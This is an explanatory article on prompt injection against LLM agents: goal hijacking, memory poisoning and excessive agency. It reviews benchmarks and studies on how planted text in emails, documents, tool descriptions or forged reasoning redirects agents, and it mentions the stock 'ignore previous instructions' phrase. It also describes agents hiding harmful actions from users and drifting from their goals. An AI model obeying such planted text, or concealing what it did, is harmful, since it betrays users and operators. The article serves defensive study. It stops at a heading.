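# Goal hijacking, memory poisoning and excessive agency in LLM-based agents

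## What do the three terms mean?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, the text that should follow. On its own, it only produces text. An LLM-based agent is a system in which an LLM also chooses and carries out actions over several steps, towards a goal that a user or operator has set. The agent acts through tools, which are functions the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a mailbox, a file or a payment system. Many agents also have a memory, which is anything they store and later read back.

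Goal hijacking is an attack that redirects an agent from its user's objective to the attacker's. Memory poisoning is an attack that plants false or hostile content in an agent's memory so that it affects later work. Excessive agency is a property of a system's design, present whenever an agent has more functions, permissions or freedom from review than its task needs, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

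### The agent loop

An LLM-based office assistant at a small firm might read the firm's mail, keep notes on suppliers, and be able to send mail and pay invoices. On Monday morning, the accountant asks it which invoices are due this week.

The software around the model first assembles a text. The text begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that describe the assistant's job and list its tools. The accountant's question comes next. The software may also fetch any of the assistant's notes that are relevant to the question. All of this goes into the context window, which is all the text the model receives at one step.

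The model uses that text to produce either an answer or a tool call. A tool call is a short, structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its settings, for example a mailbox search for "invoice" since last Friday. Ordinary software, not the model, runs the search and adds the result to the context window as more text. The model then runs again on the longer text and may call a tool to open a message, look up a supplier or make a payment. This repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a tool call. During this process the assistant may also save a note, for example that a supplier now wants payment within fourteen days. The note can be loaded into the context window in a later session, when the email it came from is no longer there.

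Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) review 78 papers on attacks and defences in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. They divide an agent's cycle into six steps: receive the prompts, retrieve stored material, reason, generate a tool call, execute it, and return the result. They treat retrieval and reasoning as optional. Writing to long-term memory is not one of the six steps, and is best thought of as an extra that only some agents have. This ability is important here because an agent without it starts each session with nothing saved from earlier ones.

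### One channel for instructions and data

The accountant's question and a stranger's email both reach the model as text in the context window, but they deserve different levels of trust. Wang and colleagues class the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, retrieved documents as partly trusted, and tool results as untrusted, since nobody fully controls the environment that tool results come from. Developers usually put separators between these parts, but the model processes the whole window as one sequence, and no mechanism stops it from treating untrusted text as an instruction.

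People noticed this before agents were common. In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an order to drop the translation and write something else, and GPT-3 obeyed, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and explained that the problem mattered in practice because developers were building products by joining a fixed instruction to whatever the user typed and sending the result to the model as a single string.

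The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds its query by pasting in what a visitor typed on a web form. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then run their own commands. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

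Prompt injection is hard to fix because language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens so far. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training a model to favour instructions from the right place or by marking off outside text. David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. David C thinks there's a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, though this is an expert's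 judgement about current models rather than a proof.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from the instructions it should follow. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, as Goodside did, and indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, document or email. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced and named the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for*. They noted that researchers had until then assumed that the attacker was also the user.

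Anyone who can email the firm can attempt an indirect injection against the office assistant, whereas a direct one requires access to the box where the accountant types. Greshake and colleagues also found that indirect injection could bypass some existing protections. At the time, Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed the same kind of prompt when it came from a web page open in the browser, even when the text was invisible to human visitors.

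### Three ways for the assistant to go wrong

Suppose the accountant asks for a summary of the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains a paragraph telling any software that reads the mailbox to send copies of the firm's supplier contracts to an outside address. When the assistant opens the message, the paragraph enters the context window along with the accountant's request. If the model treats it as an instruction, its next tool calls find the contracts and email them out. This is goal hijacking. The accountant may well still get her summary and notice nothing, because a hijacked agent can carry out the attacker's task while also completing the user's.

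Memory poisoning is slower because the false information stays in the assistant's memory until a later task uses it. For example, an attacker sends a message that looks like a routine notice from a real supplier and gives a new bank account number. While tidying up the mail, the assistant saves the number in its note on that supplier. Three weeks later, the supplier sends a genuine invoice, the accountant asks the assistant to pay it, and the assistant sends the money to the attacker's account listed in its note. By then somebody may have deleted the false notice, and a person reading through the session would find a legitimate request, a genuine invoice and a note in the assistant's own files.

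In another version of this example, there is no attacker. The firm wants the assistant only to list what is due, and the accountant makes the payments herself. But the software package that the developer chose for reading invoices can also pay them, and nobody switched off the payment function. A supplier sends a reminder about a bill the firm has already settled. The assistant mistakes the reminder for a new invoice and pays the bill a second time. Without the payment function, the same mistake would have put one wrong line in a list, which the accountant would probably have caught.

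In that last case, the misreading is an ordinary model error. The payment is an overreach, meaning an act beyond what the user or operator authorised, with no attacker involved. The excessive agency is the standing permission to make payments, a problem the firm already had before the reminder came. An auditor could have found it by comparing the assistant's tools and permissions with its job description. That check can't show whether an assistant falls for hijacking or poisoning, which somebody has to test by trying the attack.

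The three problems can also make one another worse. The same unneeded payment right would have made the stranger's email far more dangerous, because its author could have asked for money as well as contracts. According to David C, the worst possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A successful injection can also make the agent save the injected instructions to memory, so that a single hijacking has lasting effects.

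### Where the names come from

"Goal hijacking" originally had a narrower meaning than it has now. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) used it to mean making a model print a string chosen by the attacker instead of doing its job. They used it alongside "prompt leaking", which means getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions. They added short handwritten attacks to 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples and measured the attack success rate, here the share of attacked cases in which the model printed the string. The rate was 58.6% for text-davinci-002, the newest of the five GPT-3 models they compared, and 13.8% for text-ada-001. They concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable, but the results for the models in between did not fit this pattern neatly, and five old models are weak evidence of a trend. None of the models had tools, so a hijacked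 model could do little more than print unwanted text, such as an insult.

Once models could take actions, the term "goal hijacking" came to cover any replacement of a model's objective. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "agent hijacking".

The scope of "goal hijacking" is less settled. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) describes attacks that leave the user's goal alone but corrupt the way the model reaches its answer. In one example, a spam filter reads an email containing a made-up rule that only messages with active links count as spam. The filter keeps working but lets through a spam message with no links. Such attacks are better called task tampering, because they produce a wrong outcome without changing the stated goal.

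The distinction matters somewhat in practice because several defences look for a change of goal. In a spam-detection test with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues measured the share of correct verdicts each attack flipped. Adding a defensive instruction to the developers' prompt reduced that share from 100% to 64.2% for one conventional hijacking attack, but only from 92.7% to 86.9% for the false-criteria attack. I would be cautious about generalising from this result.

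In the same test, another hijacking attack, which gradually steers the model to a new topic, flipped every verdict under all three prompt-based defences.

Memory poisoning may or may not involve goal hijacking. In the case of the supplier note with the false bank account, the assistant kept to its user's goal but got a fact wrong. If a poisoned memory holds an instruction, the later session is hijacked. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this second kind in 2023 and called it "persistence". They built a chat application on GPT-4 with tools much like the office assistant's. It could read and send mail, look through an address book, and write to a simple store of notes. In one session, an injection led the model to save part of the attack text in its notes. After the researchers reset the application, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and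 then the injection took hold again. The harmless payload made the model talk like a pirate. The tools returned prepared content and touched no real systems, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would happen.

"Excessive agency" is a security practitioners' term for a vulnerability that arises when an application built on a language model has too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy (OWASP, 2023). This definition comes from version 1.0 of a list of the most serious security risks in such applications, which the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community organisation, drew up in the summer of 2023. The draft of 1 July, a month earlier, already had an entry called Excessive Agency, which advised that LLMs "should not self-police" and that the controls belong in the interfaces to other systems.

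OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Possible causes include prompt injection, an innocent but badly written prompt, and a poorly performing model. The example in the earlier version was a mail assistant that a malicious email tricks into sending spam, which makes it easy to mistake excessive agency for a side effect of prompt injection.

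## How can outside text change an agent's goal?

An attacker does not need access to the agent itself to hijack its goal. In the supplier contracts example, the attacker wrote one paragraph in an email, and the assistant carried out the rest of the attack with its own tools and permissions.

### The steps of a hijack

The attacker starts by putting text where the agent is likely to read it. They usually can't know when that will happen or what the user will have asked for by then. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) assume such an attacker in *Beyond Instruction Override*, for example a supplier who can write only where suppliers normally write and must guess which of the agent's decisions the text might affect.

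When the agent opens the message, the tool result adds the paragraph to the context window. So far the agent has done only what the accountant asked. The failure occurs when the model treats the paragraph like a request from the accountant and adds finding the contracts to its plan. Some agents write out their plans before acting, so the extra step appears in the log. With others, the first visible sign is an odd search.

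The model then produces a tool call, and the software around it executes the call with the assistant's usual permissions. The mail server would normally accept the message because it comes from an authorised account. The model can then return to the accountant's request, write the summary and report that it has finished. Zhang and colleagues score the user's task and the attack separately because a single run can complete both.

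A hijack can fail at any of these steps. The agent might never open the message, or it might lack a tool that can send files. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised the text as hostile. Zhang and colleagues had another model label a sample of runs without defences by GLM-5, one of the models they tested. GLM-5 openly rejected the planted text in 25.1% of those runs and showed no visible reaction to it in 61.5%.

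### Where the text gets in

The channels differ mainly in how much access they demand.

| Channel | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Web page | A page that the agent visits, or the right to post a comment or review on one |
| Email | The address of a mailbox that the agent reads |
| Shared document or record | An account that can write there, such as a supplier's in a shared workspace or a buyer's in a dispute file |
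| Tool description | A published tool that somebody installs, or control of a tool already in use |
| Another agent | A way to reach what that agent reads, or control of the agent |

Tool descriptions are a less obvious source of outside text. Before a model can use a tool, its context window must contain a short description of what the tool does and which settings it takes. The tool's supplier writes this description. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou et al., 2026) describes two ways an attacker can control it. The attacker can publish a tool in a public registry and wait for someone to install it. One registry, Glama, lists more than 554,000 tools. The attacker can also get a harmless tool approved and then change its description, which is known as a rug pull. Both methods take more work than sending an email, but the description then enters the context window whenever the agent loads the tool, whatever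 the user has asked for.

An agent can also receive an injection from another agent. Suppose one assistant reads a firm's mail and sends summaries to a second assistant that makes payments. If an injected sentence survives in the summary, the second assistant sees it without the rest of the email and has less context for judging it. Two of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected study attacks on systems of several agents.

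### What the attacker changes

The crudest hijack replaces the user's goal. The assistant does something else instead of writing the summary, and the accountant notices because she never receives it. A hijack that adds a hidden goal, as in the theft of the supplier contracts, is harder to detect because the assistant still delivers the requested work.

An attacker can also leave the goal in place and corrupt the plan or the standards that the model applies. *Reasoning Hijacking*, the January 2026 paper in which a spam filter learned a false rule about links, describes this kind of attack. Liu and colleagues count an attack as reasoning hijacking if it changes the model's answer without altering the user's instruction or directly ordering the model to switch tasks or give a particular answer.

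One attack on LLM-based spam filters exploits the fact that few spam emails show every typical sign of spam. It finds a sign that the email lacks, presents it as a requirement for calling an email spam, and adds a fake check that appears to test the email carefully against that requirement. The tests also covered filters for toxic comments and negative reviews. On Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the attack flipped between 93.7% and 96.1% of the verdicts that had been correct, depending on the task. Without the fake check, it flipped between 45.5% and 58.2%, so much of the effect came from giving the model ready-made reasoning.

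Liu and colleagues tested whether the spam filter was still pursuing its original goal by giving it small extra duties, such as answering in a fixed data format. Gemma kept to the format 98% of the time under the false-criteria attack, and at most 49% of the time under six conventional hijacking attacks. This is good evidence that the goal survived the false-criteria attack. However, all the tasks were simple classifications by models without tools. An agent working over many steps may find facts that contradict a false rule, or it may base further decisions on that rule.

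Finally, an attacker can falsify the outcome directly. For example, the assistant may pay the right invoice with the right tool, but use an amount or recipient supplied by the attacker. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, calls this parameter manipulation and distinguishes it from tool hijack, in which the agent calls a tool the attacker chose. Corrupted criteria and falsified outcomes are both task tampering, and they often occur together, as when a false refund rule leads the agent to issue an incorrect refund.

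### A benchmark for task tampering

Most tests of indirect prompt injection plant an instruction to do an unrelated task. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon built a benchmark in which every attack instead interferes with the task the agent is already doing. They first had to decide what counts as an attack.

Agents often have good reason to follow instructions in outside text, such as the setup steps in a software project, and an attack may consist entirely of statements, so instruction-like wording doesn't reliably identify an attack. Zhang and colleagues instead define outside text as an indirect prompt injection when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. A false statement from a source that does have authority over the matter is misinformation, which an agent ordinarily needs independent evidence to detect.

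Their main example is a buyer who wants too large a refund. The user asks the agent to settle the dispute and to base the amount on the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence puts the refund at $1,074.99. The buyer's figure is an injection because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave, a false story about damage would be misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that answer.

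Every case in the benchmark has to meet three conditions:

1. The attacker controls text that the agent encounters during the task, and writes it using only what someone in that role would know or could make up.
2. The user's request either settles the decision or names a record or procedure that settles it, and the attacker wants a different result.
3. Accepting the text leads to a specific harm that the designers defined in advance.

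Two annotators checked 111 draft cases against these conditions. They agreed least often, in 84.7% of cases, on the second condition, which concerns authority. This suggests that locating the boundary takes some judgement even when the request spells it out. The team revised or discarded the problem cases and kept 90. Of these, 28 are set in an office, where the attackers are outside companies such as suppliers and clients. Another 31 involve maintaining open-source software, where the attackers are outside contributors, and 31 involve disputes in an online marketplace, where the attacker is either the buyer or the seller.

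Within each case, the attacks target up to six different parts of the agent's decision making, but the harmful outcome is the same. For each part, the table gives the refund example and the attack success rate, which here means the share of attacked runs in which the predefined harm occurred, averaged over five models. The last column shows the rate with a filter from a defence called DRIFT, which uses a language model to remove suspected injections from tool results.

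| Target of the planted text | Refund example | No defence | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Refund $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Decision rule | Policy adds a $175 repair cost | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Expected consequences | A smaller refund will lead to a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | The system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| Reading of an observation | The $899.99 on display leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
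| Current state | The authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

There are 1,343 of these single-target attacks, plus one attack per case that combines several targets. Each model received every attack once. Without a defence, 17.0% of attacks succeeded overall, ranging from 11.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% against DeepSeek V3.1. In 77 of the 90 cases, at least one single-target attack succeeded against at least one model.

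In the "no defence" column, only attacks on the decision rule clearly did better than attacks on the objective, by 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.0 to 10.4). For each of the other four targets, the interval includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

The gap is much clearer with the filter, where attacks on the current state succeeded 9.7 percentage points more often than attacks on the objective (interval 5.9 to 14.0). The filter removed most planted orders but missed many false facts, presumably because a false fact looks like the ordinary data the agent was sent to collect.

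In one marketplace case, a buyer wanted a refund for a camera listed at 20 pictures per second that took 8.2 in the buyer's tests. The platform's policy treats such measurements as objective evidence. The seller planted text in its own test report. A plain order to deny the refund worked on none of the five models, but an invented Canon service centre report that found no fault with the camera worked on three. The case is only an illustration, and across all kinds of attack, 8 of its 60 single-target runs succeeded.

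The models also seemed less likely to treat false facts as manipulation than attacks on their objective. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly rejected an attack on its objective, it called the text manipulative 69.2% of the time. The rate was lowest when the text misstated the current state or the meaning of something the model had observed.

Restricting which tools an agent may call made little difference because, for example, an inflated refund goes through the same tool as a correct one. With Progent, a defence that checks each call against a policy derived from the user's request, 15.4% of attacks still succeeded, and the share of tasks agents completed when not under attack fell from 95.3% to 74.9%. CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, reduced the attack success rate to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of tasks when not under attack.

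The 17.0% figure does not estimate how often such attacks would succeed in real use. Each case pairs the attack with a task that leads the agent straight to the planted text, which makes the attacker's job easier. On the other hand, each request states which source should decide the matter, which a busy user may not do. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could revise the text after seeing it fail. Zhang and colleagues drafted the cases with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and acknowledge that this could have affected the results. The two Claude models they tested had the lowest and second-highest attack success rates, so the results show no obvious bias in one direction.

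### A changed bank account in a genuine thread

The office assistant can serve as a test case for the authority-based definition. Suppose a new message in a genuine email thread with a supplier gives a new account number for future payments, and the account belongs to a criminal. The message contains no orders, so a check for instruction-like wording would let it through.

If the accountant has told the assistant to pay invoices using the firm's supplier register, the message in the email thread is clearly an injection, because the payment details should come from the register. An honest notice of a new account would not be an attack, because it would do no harm. In either case, the assistant should use the account number in the register and tell the accountant about the discrepancy.

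The result changes if the accountant asks the assistant to pay the supplier according to the supplier's latest email, because the supplier is then the authority on its own account number. Zhang and colleagues apply a similar principle in one of their prompts for the office setting, where each outside company's documents are authoritative only for that company's own information. A false number from another company in the thread is still an injection, because that company has no authority to speak for the supplier, but a false number from the supplier itself is misinformation.

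A message from a criminal who has broken into the supplier's mailbox is harder to classify. It is an injection if "source" means the supplier, because the criminal has no authority, but it is misinformation if "source" means the mailbox. The assistant sees the same words from the same address in both cases. The benchmark doesn't cover this situation, because its attackers can't tamper with anyone else's data.

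So the definition's usefulness depends on the firm's rules about who decides what. If the rule were that account numbers come from the register, and that staff change the register only after phoning a number already on file, the false message would be an injection under every reading. The software could then enforce the rule at the point of payment without judging whether the email is genuine.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

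Developers separate the parts of the context window with special tokens that mark each part's role, such as system, user or tool output. Training is supposed to teach the model to obey the user and to treat tool output only as information. But outside text that imitates these tokens can pass for a message from the user, as Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*.

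An attacker may not need to imitate the role markers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models judge who is speaking largely from how the text sounds. To test this, they wrapped the same passages of web text in different role markers and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise the role. Because the text was the same under each marker, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

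Next, they marked real user messages as tool output and ran the probe on them. The probe still gave the messages an average probability of being user text that ranged from 76% to 88% across four models. If the models had relied on the markers, the probe would have classed the messages as tool output.

This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues hid the same command, to upload a secret file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied only the framing around the command, for example by labelling it as text from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated it most like user text.

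A second experiment gives better evidence that style causes the problem. The researchers planted text that imitated a model's own private reasoning and argued for complying with a harmful request. The text worked about 61% of the time across six OpenAI models. When the researchers reworded the arguments to remove that style, the rate fell to about 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones.

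Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar attacks, and are therefore vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. They probed four moderate-sized models, so larger models may behave differently. There is also some evidence against a single explanation. Russinovich altered the internal activity of five open models while they read tool results, which largely stopped tool hijacks but only partly stopped parameter manipulation. In parameter manipulation, the attacker's influence became detectable only as the model wrote the false value into a tool call. He also found that the internal signal for roles affected whether one model followed injections, but not whether another did.

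Role confusion seems to explain why models follow disguised orders better than it explains why they believe false facts, because a model can correctly identify a false account number as tool output and still believe it.

Making agents ignore all instructions in outside text would not help. Wang and colleagues point out that many real tasks depend on what the agent finds as it works, such as tasks that require it to follow a configuration file or choose an action based on whether a condition holds. A user may also tell an agent to follow the instructions in a document. Russinovich treats this as a separate problem of delegated authority, since the user arguably wanted the agent to obey the document. Ye and colleagues note that a model trained to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will also treat the user's own requests that way.

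### Jailbreaking and goal drift

Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for making a drug. The attacker is usually the user, whereas in goal hijacking the user is normally the victim. The hijacked action may also be harmless in itself. Emailing a contract is part of an office assistant's job, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to stop an attacker from triggering that action.

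The methods used for jailbreaking and hijacking overlap, however. Ye and colleagues used forged reasoning both to jailbreak chat models and to hijack agents. They count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when it imitates a more privileged role, such as the system prompt. Some attacks also share features of both categories. Zhao and colleagues study a scenario in which an authorised user manipulates an agent into long sequences of actions that the operator has forbidden. The agent acts through tools, as in a hijacking, but the victim is the operator, and the user gets what they wanted.

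In goal drift, an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal with no attacker involved. For example, an assistant told to clear a backlog of invoices might start marking doubtful ones as settled because that shortens the list. This could look just like a hijacking by a supplier who wants an unpaid bill to disappear.

To tell them apart, an investigator needs a record of everything the agent read, including tool descriptions and recalled notes. Even a suspicious sentence in that record doesn't prove an attack, because an agent can mistake innocent text, such as a newsletter's request to forward it to colleagues, for an instruction. An agent can also lose track of its instructions without reading any outside text. Ye and colleagues found that the later a passage came in a long system prompt, the less the model represented it as system text, and adding more system markers did not help. A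 developer's rule near the end of a long prompt may therefore have less influence.

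## How often does goal hijacking succeed in tests?

Published success rates for goal hijacking range from zero to more than 80%. Some models resist better than others, but much of the spread comes from the tests, which differ in who wrote the attacks, how many tries the attacker had and what denominator the researchers used to calculate the rate.

### How a test works

To build a test, researchers write an ordinary task for the agent, such as paying a bill saved in a file. They also choose a goal for the attacker, such as moving money to another account, and plant instructions for it in something the agent will read, in this case the bill. Then they run the agent in a simulated bank and check automatically whether it sent money to that account.

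An attack success rate depends on which attempts researchers count. Suppose an agent faces 100 attacks, carries out 15 of them and produces garbled output in another 40. The success rate is 15% across all the attacks, but 25% across the 60 where the agent produced usable output. The 15% figure is closer to an attacker's actual chances against that agent, while the 25% figure better measures how readily the model follows planted text.

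### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang et al., 2024) was one of the first benchmarks for agents with tools. It combines 17 user tasks with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review tells the agent to book an appointment. Thirty of the instructions tell the agent to do direct harm, such as unlocking the user's front door. The other 32 tell it to steal data, and count as successful only if the agent both fetches the data and emails it to the attacker.

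Each case starts halfway through the task. The researchers give the model a tool result that already contains the planted instruction and look at what it does next, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would have come across the text on its own.

Zhan and colleagues tested 30 agents. GPT-4, given a prompt that explained how to use tools, followed 23.6% of the planted instructions. Adding a stock phrase that told the model to ignore its previous instructions raised the rate to 47.0%. The same phrase lowered Claude 2's rate from 11.4% to 3.4%, perhaps because Claude 2 had learned to recognise it. A version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for tool use followed only 6.6% of the planted instructions without the phrase and 7.1% with it. These rates exclude unusable outputs.

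*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on whole tasks, in which they must choose their own tools, find the information and finish the job. The tasks take place in four simulated settings: an office, a travel agency, a bank and the workplace chat service Slack. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gave 629 cases. Ordinary code judges the outcome, because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack a language model used as the judge.

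AgentDojo also measures how many tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, which helps explain a low attack success rate. Command R+, a model from Cohere, completed 25.4% of tasks, and attacks on it succeeded in 1.0% of cases. It may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. GPT-4o completed 69.0% of tasks, and the same attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, although Claude 3 Opus completed 66.6% of tasks and attacks on it succeeded in only 11.3% of cases.

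One way to tell whether an agent resisted an attack or was simply unable to do the attacker's task is to give it the same task as an ordinary user request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo includes this check. If the agent fails the ordinary request too, its failure under attack is not evidence of resistance.

The success rate depended heavily on the attack's wording. The attack behind the figures above was a fake message from the user asking the agent to do the attacker's task before the original one. Three other wordings each succeeded in less than 6% of cases against GPT-4o. Using the wrong name for the user cut the success rate from 45.8% to 23.2%. When Debenedetti and colleagues counted a case as a success if any of the four wordings worked, the rate was about ten percentage points higher than with the best wording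 alone.

Results also varied by task. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, where the attacker controlled much of the text that the tools returned. One attack in the travel setting, which required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email out the user's personal details, never succeeded. The agent often did only one of the two, which the benchmark counts as a failed attack even though either action could harm the user.

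The automatic check can miss successful injections for a similar reason. It inspects the final state of the simulated world, so an attacker's tool call can run without counting as a success. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), this happened when the agent had not yet read the data that the attacker wanted it to send.

### Newer models on AgentDojo

Current models do much better against AgentDojo's original attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested the "important message" attack on two 2026 models in the banking setting and recorded no successes in 20 cases for either. With so few cases, an attack with a true success rate of 14% would still record no successes about 5% of the time.

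In separate runs, the researcher added a gateway that blocks unauthorised tool calls. It stopped seven calls that would have served the attacker, including payments and two password changes, so the models were apparently not immune to hijacking.

In *AutoDojo* (2026), the standard attack succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent Chinese model, in less than 10% of cases with no added defence. A filter called PIGuard cut this to zero. Attacks generated by the AutoDojo software succeeded in 8.2% of cases despite the filter, more often than the standard attack had without it.

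The success rate also depends on how specific the user's request is. In the banking setting, AutoDojo's attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent (for example, "deal with this bill"), but 13.9% of the time when the user spelled the task out (for example, "pay £40 to this account").

A good result on AgentDojo may not carry over to a different test. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, let through 1.9% of attacks on AgentDojo and more than four times that share on the newer benchmark from *AgentDyn* (2026). Some benchmarks are also sensitive to details that should be irrelevant. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that putting threatening words into tool names greatly changed attack success on two other benchmarks, but only slightly on AgentDojo.

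Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks and defence papers still test mainly against handwritten templates, although 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed use automated search to find effective text. A model can therefore score well because its developers saw the templates, or similar text, while training it.

### New attacks and repeated attempts

An evaluation in January 2025 showed how much a fixed set of attacks can understate the danger. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST and now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes this model as one of the most resistant on AgentDojo at the time.

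The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in AgentDojo's office setting. Staff from the US and UK institutes then wrote new attacks for this model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time. The staff developed the attacks on a random sample of user tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back, so that the result would not depend on tailoring attacks to individual tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, even though they weren't designed for them.

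CAISI then tested five attacker goals separately. They included sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious program, and carrying out a ransom scheme in which the agent emails out the user's five largest files, deletes them and demands money for their return. On a single try, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between goals. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked, the average rose to 80%.

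An attack that fails once may work the next time because a model's output is partly random. Someone who can email the office assistant every day can try repeatedly, but most benchmarks, including AgentDojo, test each attack only once.

### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed attacks from a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan AI, a security company, hosted the competition with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

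Four of the 41 scenarios served only as a pilot. In 18 of the 41, the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping or handling email. In 15, it worked on software, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. In one email scenario, a user asks the agent for urgent messages, and a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

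In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid that anything was wrong. Code checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. This standard is harder to meet than AgentDojo's. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it well enough in only about half of those, so its overall success rate was 8.5%.

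That was the highest rate of the 13. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a rate of 4.8%. Anthropic's three Claude models had rates of 1.3% (Haiku 4.5), 1.0% (Sonnet 4.5) and 0.5% (Opus 4.5), the lowest in the competition. OpenAI's GPT-5 models also had notably lower rates than most. The remaining models were from Amazon, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All 13 models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for their successors.

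Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents using ordinary tools, 3.13% against agents operating a computer, and 2.51% against agents doing software work. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the software scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real work sessions, which may resemble the material developers use in safety training. The order differed for some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was most vulnerable when operating a computer, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded.

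The success rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per attempt, per submission or per scenario. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's reply and decide whether to submit the attack for judging. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. One attempt in 200 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, yet participants found at least one attack that worked against it in 13 of the 37 main scenarios. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found at least one in all 37.

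General ability neither reliably protected models nor clearly made them easier to attack, although more capable models had seemed easier to attack on AgentDojo. Across the 13 models, attack success rates correlated weakly with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions (r = −0.31), and the correlation could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores but quite different attack success rates. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

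The paper describes its figures as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That is too strong, because the rates average over beginners, early experiments and attempts that worked but did not fool the judge, and a skilled attacker could well beat that average. The attackers did have unusual advantages, however. They could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which action they had to trigger and faced models without the extra filters that some developers normally run.

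Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its own model performed best. Participants saw the models only under random false names, so they probably didn't go easier on any one company. But the scenarios may still have happened to suit some models' training better than others'.

### Whether attacks transfer between models

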